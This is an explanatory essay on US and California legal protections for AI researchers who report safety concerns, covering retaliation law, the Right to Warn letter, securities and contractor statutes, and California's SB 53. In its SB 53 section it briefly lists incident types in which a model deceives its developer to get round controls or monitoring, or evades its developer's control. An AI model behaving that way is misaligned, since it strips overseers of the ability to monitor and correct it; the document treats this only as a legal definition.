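# Legal protections for AI researchers who raise safety concerns, and how well workers know them

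## What protects an AI researcher who raises a safety concern

Researchers at AI companies see test results, security arrangements and release decisions long before regulators or the public do. A researcher who reports a concern about any of these to a manager, a government office or a journalist is a whistleblower in the everyday sense, but the legal sense is narrower. Workers in the United States, where many of the companies that train the most capable models are based, have no general right to speak up about danger. Their protection depends on what they report, whom they tell and which statute covers them, and legislators wrote most of those statutes with other industries in mind.

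### At-will employment and its limits

Employment in the US is usually at will, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason, or for none, unless a law or contract forbids it. Under that rule alone, a company could fire a researcher for sending a memo raising a safety concern, admit that the memo was the reason, and owe her nothing. Three bodies of law limit an employer's freedom to do this.

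Whistleblower statutes forbid retaliation (dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm) against a worker who makes a protected disclosure, a report that the law shields because of what it contains, who makes it and who receives it. Congress has passed these statutes industry by industry. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining among the industries with their own laws, and finds no federal equivalent for AI. States have their own statutes, and 44 states also recognise a "public policy exception" to at-will employment, but courts have read that exception narrowly, requiring the worker to identify a specific statutory violation.

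Labour law can protect workers without anyone having to show that the employer broke a law. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector workers, with or without a union, the right to concerted activity, which means acting together, or one acting on behalf of others, for their mutual aid or protection. Two researchers who object together to something that affects their working conditions may therefore have protection that one researcher with the same concern lacks. The Act does not cover supervisors with real authority over other workers.

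The third body of law deals with contracts. Researchers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to share confidential information, but some rules stop employers from enforcing it to block particular reports. For instance, Rule 21F-17(a) under the Securities Exchange Act forbids companies to prevent anyone from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These rules do not by themselves give a dismissed researcher her job back, so she would also need a retaliation claim.

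### The four elements of a retaliation claim

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, investigates retaliation complaints under 25 statutes. According to OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025), all 25 require a worker to show four elements: a protected act, the employer's knowledge of it, a harm, and a causal link between the act and the harm.

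The first requirement is a protected act, which each statute defines separately. Reporting a concern to management often counts, as does giving information to an agency or to Congress. Under OSHA's manual for its investigators, the worker generally needs only a reasonable, good-faith belief that a violation or hazard existed. A researcher who turns out to be wrong can still win if someone with the same knowledge could have believed the same thing.

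Next, a person who made or influenced the decision must have known of the report, or at least suspected it. Investigators may infer this from the circumstances, as in the manual's example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, made by the only lathe operator. The same can apply to AI evaluations. If three people ran a test, an anonymous report about it points to those three, which makes it easier to prove that the company knew who reported but also makes it harder for the reporter to stay anonymous. If an executive who didn't know of the report signs the dismissal, but a lower manager recommended it because of the report, that manager's knowledge and motive count as the executive's.

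An employer's action can count as retaliation if it might dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. Firing and demotion are the obvious examples, but OSHA also lists ostracism, blacklisting and transfer to less interesting work with fewer chances of promotion. Moving a researcher off a company's main model would plausibly qualify.

Employers usually dispute causation by giving another reason for the firing. Few managers write in a termination letter that they fired someone for reporting, so investigators look at timing, hostile remarks, how the company treated others with the same record, and whether its explanation has changed.

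### Who has to prove what

Suppose a researcher reports a safety concern in March and loses her job in April. Her manager resented the report, but she had also missed two deadlines, and the company says it fired her for those. The judge believes that the report played a substantial part in the firing, but also thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have fired her over the deadlines anyway. (Courts do not put numbers on such judgements; the figure only makes the legal standards easier to compare.) The result depends on which of three standards the statute uses.

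| Standard | Where it applies | What the worker must show | What the employer must show to escape | Who wins the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Workplace safety (section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act) and two smaller statutes | The employer would not have acted without the report | Nothing further | Employer |
| Motivating factor | Six environmental statutes | The report was a substantial factor | It would more likely than not have acted anyway | Employer |
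| Contributing factor | Sixteen statutes, among them those for aviation, nuclear power and securities fraud | The report was one factor in the action, even if a minor one | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Worker |

Every row uses the same facts. Under the last standard, doubt counts against the employer, because "clear and convincing" means highly probable or reasonably certain, and a 60 per cent probability is too low.

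Courts can disagree about what a worker must prove even when the legal standard favours workers. Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, where securities rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of a trading desk pressed him to support their business strategies in his reports. He told his supervisor, who later recommended his removal despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS fired him in early 2012. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects reports of fraud at publicly traded companies, and won before a jury. An appeals court vacated the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jurors to look for retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that a worker must prove that the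 report contributed to the dismissal but need not prove retaliatory intent. This matters for AI researchers because a manager can push someone out without malice, sincerely believing that the researcher is slowing the team down.

Murray then lost his verdict a second time. The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three judges found this too loose and held that the report must cause or help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The report affects how the company carries out the dismissal but may not have helped cause it. The ruling cancelled a $903,300 award and $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In Murray's *Petition for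 a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), his lawyers counted eight federal circuits that had adopted the looser definition, and OSHA's manual uses it too. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), and Murray still had no final judgment almost fourteen years after his dismissal. The stricter reading therefore stands in New York. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has used the looser wording, though in a railway case.

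The standard's practical effect is harder to judge. OSHA's statistics for the fiscal years 2018 to 2023 record 803 determinations in Sarbanes-Oxley cases. Investigators upheld nine complaints and dismissed 466. Another 156 ended in settlement, 89 moved to federal court before the Labor Department had finished, and the workers withdrew the rest. Counting both settlements and upheld complaints, workers got some positive result in about 21 per cent of cases. The equivalent figure for section 11(c), which has a much stricter but-for test, is about 27 per cent. This comparison doesn't show that the easier standard hurts workers, because a complaint about securities fraud is a different kind of case from one about a missing guardrail, and the figures exclude court outcomes and settlement amounts. But a researcher protected by a statute with a "contributing factor" standard still can't expect to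 win at the agency.

### Lawful dangers and confidential evidence

These protections all require a protected act, which is often hard to establish when the concern is about AI. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point on 4 June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter came weeks after news that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to give up the right to criticise the company or lose vested equity. Seven signers gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six stayed anonymous, including four who then worked at OpenAI, so Nanda was the only one of the five current employees to sign openly. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio,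 Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Ordinary whistleblower protections, the signers argued, concentrate on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits.
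2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

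The signers qualified the fourth request by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but should remain free to go public until then. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold favour stronger protection but would limit it differently. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), they write that a law that is too broad could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to competitors, and they think it sensible for a federal bill to cover reports of danger made inside the company or to government officials but not to the press. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone inside the company or the government can and will act on a report.

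The letter created no legal rights. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee in response, and Google did not respond to requests for comment. A company hotline meets only part of the letter's second request, which also included a route to regulators and independent experts. Legislators have since added some legal protections, notably through SB 53, the California frontier AI law signed in September 2025.

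The signers' argument was mostly right about the law in 2024. The exceptions included New York's statute, which covers serious and specific dangers to public health or safety, and the right of railroad workers to report hazardous conditions. But Bullock and Arnold consider California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for workers at frontier AI companies, and it covers only violations of law. Protection for reasonable belief helps a researcher who mistakenly thinks the company broke a rule, but not one who knows that no rule exists.

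The proof of a dangerous capability is usually in internal test logs, and if a researcher copies them, her employer can also say it fired her for breaching her NDA. Wilson and colleagues think the conflict with trade secrets is smaller than companies fear. The finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, even if the training method is, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act has an exemption for disclosures to a lawyer or a government official, though not to the press.

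### Three concerns to test the law against

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine evaluation shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if someone makes some effort to get round its safeguards. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold find it highly uncertain whether this is illegal. Their example combines a misleading statement with a dangerous product, which the law treats very differently, so this section considers the two separately and adds a case about security.

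In **concern (a), the omitted evaluation**, a company publishes a safety report with a new model but leaves out an evaluation on which the model did badly, and a researcher who ran the evaluation knows it. The report is a public statement, and if it is misleading, it may break laws that aren't specific to AI. OpenAI employees tried this route in a July 2024 complaint to the SEC. As Wilson and colleagues describe it, the employees alleged that the company had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. By the same reasoning, employees have less to report if their company makes no public commitments.

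Concern (b) is about a danger that is lawful. In internal tests, a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks. The company breaks no rule and conceals nothing it has a duty to disclose. It decides to release the model with safeguards that the researcher believes a determined user could defeat within days. Even if she is right about the danger, she may have no violation to report.

**Concern (c): the unguarded weights.** A researcher discovers that hundreds of staff and contractors could copy a model's weights without leaving a trace. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. Nobody has stolen anything yet. Whether the company has broken a law may depend on what it has promised customers, investors or the government about its security. Whom the researcher tells also matters more here than in the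 other two cases, because an accurate description of the weakness would help a thief.

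## Which safety concerns general United States law protects

Some general whistleblower laws protect a researcher only if she suspects that someone has broken the law. Others also cover a danger to the public that no law forbids.

### Laws that require a suspected violation

Most AI researchers would rely on California Labor Code section 1102.5, because most people who work on frontier models work in California. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She may tell a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The protection applies whether or not reporting is part of her job, according to the text on FindLaw, current to January 2025. This helps people who run safety evaluations, since an employer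 could otherwise argue that passing on a bad result was ordinary work. The statute also forbids a company to punish someone because it thinks she may report in future, or because a family member has.

In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report can be legally protected even if the person who receives it already knew about the violation. On a small AI team, a manager who hears a complaint about a missing evaluation often already knows that it is missing.

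An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the worker and pay her lost wages, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that the employer may also owe her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, since the legislature strengthened the law in 2020, her attorney's fees. The penalty is trivial for a large AI company, so the lost pay matters more, especially if she had unvested shares. Section 1102.6 also gives her the "contributing factor" standard of proof. But section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches trade-secret confidentiality, so sending an agency the full test logs is riskier than telling it what the tests found.

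Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law, protects employees who report fraud at companies with publicly registered securities or at subsidiaries included in those companies' consolidated accounts. It therefore covers the US staff of Google DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, is publicly listed. The text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* protects a worker who reasonably believes she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on shareholder fraud. She must report it to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include state regulators, so a complaint to California's attorney general would fall under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code instead.

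A worker who wins under section 806 gets her job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and her legal costs. If the Labor Department has not reached a final decision after 180 days, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Her employment contract cannot waive these rights or force her into arbitration.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers better remedies for securities whistleblowers, including double back pay and direct access to federal court, but only to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty Trust that he suspected securities violations, and he said the company dismissed him for it. He had not told the SEC, but the Ninth Circuit let his Dodd-Frank claim go ahead. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) because the Act does not protect someone who has reported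 only inside the company. No justice dissented, although three did not join all of Justice Ginsburg's opinion, according to Willamette Law Online's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018).

Dodd-Frank therefore protects a researcher only if she reports to the SEC before the company retaliates. If she tells only her manager and the company fires her the next day, a later report to the SEC will not bring that firing under the Act. Once she has told the SEC, the Act protects her even if the company punishes her for what she told her manager. Dodd-Frank also applies at unlisted companies, because securities law forbids them to defraud their investors too. A researcher at an unlisted AI company who thinks it is misleading its investors has no ordinary section 806 claim, but she can get Dodd-Frank protection by going to the SEC first.

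The False Claims Act also requires a suspected violation, in this case fraud against the federal government. It protects employees, contractors and agents who take lawful steps to stop the fraud, which can include complaining internally. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. For example, a contract might require an AI model to pass certain security tests. If the company knows that the model failed but tells the agency that it passed and sends a bill, a researcher who objects has a plausible claim. She has no such claim if the company sells a model that she considers dangerous but describes it accurately.

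### Laws that also protect reports of danger

New York Labor Law section 740 protects a worker who reports something she reasonably believes either violates the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (Justia, *2022 New York Laws*, 2022). The older version, still on Justia, required a violation that itself created such a danger, so it did not cover reports of lawful dangers or of most harmless violations. New York removed that requirement in January 2022.

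The statute is also broad in whom it covers. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* includes former employees and individual contractors in its definition of an employee. A worker may tell a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators, courts, regulators and police. Before going to a public body she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip that step in five situations:

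- The danger is imminent and serious.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead the company to destroy evidence or hide the problem.
- The problem could be expected to endanger a child.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone.
- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct it.

The last exception fits many disputes over AI releases, because executives may already know about the problem from test results when they decide to release the model.

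A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It can also award punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. But it can make a worker pay the employer's legal costs if her case had no basis in law or fact, which is a reason to get advice before suing.

The law protecting federal employees uses nearly the same phrase as New York's. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit judged whether a danger was specific enough under that law by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. New York courts do not have to follow that decision, but its three factors are a useful guide for a researcher writing a report. "This model could be catastrophic" would probably be too vague. The researcher could instead write "Testers got working attack code in 14 of 20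 attempts, and we release on Tuesday," which indicates how likely the harm is and when it could begin.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, Illinois similarly protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. But few frontier researchers work there.

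Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act also covers danger, but only danger to workers. It protects most private-sector employees who complain about their own working conditions to OSHA or to their employer. Some AI companies test whether their models can help with biology experiments. A biologist on such a project is protected if she complains that staff handle a pathogen carelessly, but not if she warns that the model could help a stranger spread it. The remedies are also weaker, because a worker cannot bring the case herself and depends on the Labor Department to sue for her job and back pay. California also protects reports of unsafe working conditions, according to a state notice that CSU Dominguez Hills reproduces, but that protection is likewise limited to danger to workers.

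### What a government contract changes

A researcher in California who works for a federal contractor can have some of the protection that New York gives everyone. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. According to the text on GovInfo, it protects reports of gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, legal violations related to a contract, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A parallel law for contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, also on GovInfo, has the same provision on public danger.

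Under section 4712, the danger a worker reports may not have to involve the federal contract. The item on public danger is the only one in the section's list that doesn't mention a federal contract, a grant or federal funds. The statute also covers "an employee of a contractor" without requiring that she work on the government project. Read literally, the law would protect a researcher who reports a danger from her company's consumer chatbot if a different team at the company sells software to the Department of Energy. A company would probably argue that Congress was writing a law about contracting and did not mean to regulate everything a contractor does. The literal reading seems to me to fit the grammar better, but a worker who relies on it without a lawyer's advice could be risking her job.

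The law also protects her only if she reports to certain recipients. Outside the company, these are members of Congress and congressional committee staff, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, the federal employees who oversee the contract, law enforcement officials and courts. Inside the company, she must report to a manager or other employee responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. A research lead may not have that responsibility, so it is safer to include the compliance or legal team.

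A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general, who investigates. The head of the agency can order the company to reinstate her and pay her losses and legal costs. If the agency refuses, or does nothing for 210 days, she can sue in federal court. The "contributing factor" standard applies, and no employment agreement can waive her rights.

The main exception is for intelligence agencies. If a researcher's employer has a contract with one, the law does not cover her disclosures about that agency's activities or about anything she discovered while doing the contract work. The law also does not give anyone a right to disclose classified information.

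These protections depend on the company having a relevant contract or grant, which can change quickly. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military-use agreements. Companies also sell to agencies through cloud providers, which may make them subcontractors or merely suppliers. Federal agencies must ensure that contractors tell their employees about these rights in writing, so a researcher who has received such a notice has good evidence that the law applies to her.

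### What a stock listing changes at Anthropic

In late November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in a report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The IBTimes UK article added that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their IPO price that day. Anthropic had been listed for less than a week. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after an offering at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

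The listing brought Anthropic's employees under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who tells her supervisor that she reasonably suspects the company of misleading shareholders now has federal protection without first going to the SEC. Section 806 depends on whether a company has registered securities, regardless of who controls it, so Anthropic's unusual ownership does not affect this protection. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that the co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Employees of SpaceX, which also develops AI models, gained the same protection when it listed in June.

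Going public also gives employees more company statements to check. On Anthropic's first day of trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the promise in full. An employee who knew that managers had released a model without that confidence could argue that the promise misled investors. The company would answer that the promise was too general for any investor to rely on, and courts often accept that argument. A specific false statement, such as a claim that a model passed a test it failed, would be much easier to report as fraud.

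SEC rules also require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. An inaccurate description could breach an SEC rule, and section 806 covers reports of such breaches. A listed company's audit committee must accept anonymous complaints from employees, but this requirement covers only accounting and auditing.

Section 806 still does not cover most of what Axios described. Believing that a model is too dangerous is different from believing that someone has committed fraud. The statute also does not protect an interview with a journalist, even about fraud, because journalists are not among the recipients it covers. If a company fires someone in October over an internal complaint and lists its shares in November, the listing does not ordinarily give her a section 806 claim for the firing.

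### The three concerns under each law

The table covers a researcher who works where the law applies, has reasonable grounds for her belief and reports it to a recipient the law recognises. For the federal contractor law, her employer must also have a federal contract. The table leaves out SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

| Law | (a) Omitted evaluation | (b) Lawful danger | (c) Unguarded weights |
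|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Likely, if the omission makes the safety report deceptive | No | Only if the weak security breaks a law or rule |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Likely, if the omission could mislead investors | No | Only if the company has misdescribed its security to investors or customers |
| Dodd-Frank | Likely, if it could mislead investors and she has told the SEC | No | Only if the company has misled investors about its security and she has told the SEC |
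| False Claims Act | Only if the company used the report to obtain federal money | No | Only if the company falsely claimed to meet a contract's security terms |
| Federal contractor law | Likely, if the hidden result shows a serious danger or a breach of the contract | Arguably yes | Arguably yes |
| Section 11(c) | No | No | No |
| New York section 740 | Likely, as a deception or a danger | Likely, if the danger is specific enough | Possible, but harder to show |

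**The omitted evaluation** is the concern most likely to be protected, because the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices and California bans false advertising. Even an unlisted company may therefore break the law by publishing a misleading safety report. Whether an omission is deceptive depends on what the report says about the subject. If the report doesn't discuss cyberattacks, leaving out a cyber evaluation may make it incomplete without making it deceptive. Leaving out a test that found serious cyber risk looks much worse if the report says that testing found none.

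The researcher does not need the SEC to agree with her or take up the case, which matters because enforcement has been limited. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), which the law firm Debevoise wrote for companies, notes that the SEC lists the accuracy of AI claims among its examination priorities. As of March 2026, however, the SEC under its current chairman had brought only one AI-related fraud case.

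If the danger is lawful, the four laws that require a violation do not protect her. The Institute for Law & AI reaches the same conclusion about section 1102.5, using the example of a model that can help with bioweapons. The federal exemption for trade secrets does not cover her either, because it applies only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. New York also lets her refuse to take part in an activity that she reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to the public, while California lets her refuse only if taking part would result in a violation.

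A court ruling could change which dangers the law prohibits. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. If the groups won, New York workers could cite the judgment, because the state's section 740 defines "law" to include court decisions. California's section 1102.5 refers only to statutes, rules and regulations, so a ruling based on judge-made law might not help workers there.

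**The unguarded weights** are hard to report as a violation of data security law because most such laws protect only personal information, which model weights are not. A company can therefore comply with those laws by protecting its customers' addresses, even if it leaves its most dangerous model open to hundreds of contractors. Unless the company has overstated its security, the researcher has to argue that the weak security is dangerous, as New York law allows, but the harm depends on a theft that has not happened and on what the thief does next. Evidence of attempted break-ins, or of how quickly someone could misuse the model, would make the danger less speculative.

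### How much general law leaves uncovered

The Right to Warn signers thought ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate for AI. The Institute for Law & AI agrees that the law has important gaps but calls California's statute "quite strong". Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, argue that a new law protecting AI employees who report violations would probably be redundant in California unless it added something, such as protection for reports of danger. They criticised the working group's draft for omitting section 1102.5 from its account of existing law.

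Existing law does protect researchers who report violations. A California researcher who tells her manager that a published safety report is deceptive can already claim lost pay and legal fees if her employer retaliates, under a standard of proof that favours her. The law firm Debevoise warns its corporate readers that people dismissed after raising concerns about weak AI safeguards may sue under California's section 1102.5 or New York's section 740. This suggests that employers' lawyers take these laws seriously, though it doesn't show that such workers would win. The warning groups the two statutes together, but only New York's covers concerns about safeguards that are weak but lawful.

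The signers' complaint about lawful dangers holds under general law in California, but much less so in New York. Suppose two researchers at the same company, one in San Francisco and one in New York, send their managers the same memo about a lawful but dangerous release. The New Yorker has a good argument for protection under her state's general law, while the Californian has none under hers and would need a federal contract and a judge willing to read section 4712 literally. The public policy exception might help the Californian, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that even a lawyer often can't predict whether it will apply. She may therefore have to decide whether to send the memo without knowing if she is protected.

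Bullock and Arnold also objected to a suggestion in the working group's draft that protection for reports of danger might depend on a breach of company policy. They argued that such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong safety policies, because every commitment would give employees something more to report. Laws against deception create a milder version of the same incentive. Legal duties do not, because a company cannot avoid them by making no commitments. Each new duty also extends section 1102.5 automatically, because once a statute requires an AI company to publish or secure something, an employee who reports that the company has failed to do so is reporting a violation.

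## California's frontier AI law and the federal AI whistleblower bill

SB 53, which California's governor signed on 29 September 2025, gives AI developers new legal duties, so their employees have more violations to report. It also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. A bill in Congress would protect more people and more kinds of report, but it has not passed.

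### New duties for employees to report on

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

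In January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That list is almost a year old and probably too short. Companies don't always publish how much computing power they used, so an employee may know better than an outsider whether the law covers her employer.

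Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments under the framework, including the results. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

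Any California employee who reports a breach of these duties can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, whatever her job, and SB 53 expressly confirms this. For example, a product designer who learns that her company has hidden a serious incident from the state can report it to the attorney general under that section. Without SB 53, she would first have had to find another law that the company broke by hiding the incident.

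### Which employees can report a lawful danger

The protection for reports of danger is in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, and it covers far fewer people. It applies only to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
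- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Coverage depends on an employee's responsibilities, so an engineer who trains models could find alarming results that the safety team has never seen and still have no protection for reporting them as a danger.

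It is still unclear how many employees the definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff, because anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing theft of the weights. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk. One detail of the wording favours the broad reading, at least for security staff. The rules on company incident reports count a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury, but the Labor Code version also counts property damage, which is a much more likely result.

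The definition leaves out contractors. Amendments to the bill removed them and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models or attack them to find weaknesses. The Institute suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. Outside firms that evaluate models have no protection either.

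The table compares five people who might learn of a danger. The last column shows each person's legal position under the federal bill if Congress passed it in its current form.

| Person | Reports a lawful catastrophic danger under SB 53 | Reports a breach of SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who evaluates models for catastrophic risk | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who secures the weights | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
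| Engineer with no responsibility for risk | Probably not covered | Covered by section 1102.5 | Covered |
| Individual contractor who tests models | Not covered, unless a court treats her as an employee | Not covered, with the same exception | Covered |
| Former employee | Unclear, because SB 53 does not mention former staff | Unclear | Covered |

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. New York's test for dangers to the public uses similar words, but the link to a catastrophic risk makes California's much harder to meet, because such a risk must satisfy all of these conditions:

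1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. The harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

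A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The law also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful activities of the federal government.

The Institute objects that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small to report. Serious injuries count too, so an incident that threatened to kill ten people and badly injure another 45 would be large enough. But the Institute is right to worry that a researcher may stay silent if her protection seems to depend on how many people a model might hurt, because she can often tell that a model is dangerous without being able to estimate that number. In New York, a significant danger to one person can be enough for protection.

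The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up over time. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the example of chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their delusions, which can contribute to mental health crises. If an employee had evidence that a chatbot was likely to contribute to a hundred suicides over a year, the risk would probably not qualify as catastrophic, because each suicide would be a separate incident.

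The definition requires the developer to have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, but the dangerous model can be a smaller general-purpose one from the same company.

### Recipients, the anonymous channel and notice to staff

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

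The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send incident reports there. An employee who tells that office about a breach of SB 53 can rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency. If she reports a danger that doesn't break the law, she may have no protection. The attorney general is a safer choice because the law names the attorney general for both kinds of report. Journalists are not on the list, and a company lawyer may not be either, unless he has authority over the employee or is a covered employee.

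Large frontier developers must also provide a reasonable way for covered employees to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause to have a retaliation claim under section 1107.1. The Institute points out that an employee who makes a sincere report on evidence too weak to show reasonable cause has no claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes her, even though she used the channel as the law intended.

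Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can keep a notice posted in the workplace, give the same information to new staff, and send it periodically to remote workers. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure she acknowledges it. The second method is more useful to an employee who is unsure whether the law covers her, because a notice addressed to her suggests the company thinks it does.

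### Proof and remedies under SB 53

A covered employee who sues can use the "contributing factor" standard, under which the researcher with two missed deadlines won in the earlier example. The company can defend itself only with legitimate reasons independent of the report.

She can also ask a court for a temporary order during the case, such as one blocking a dismissal. The court must grant suitable relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for something unrelated to her claim. For someone with a mortgage, or a visa that depends on her job, a quick order may help more than a large award several years later.

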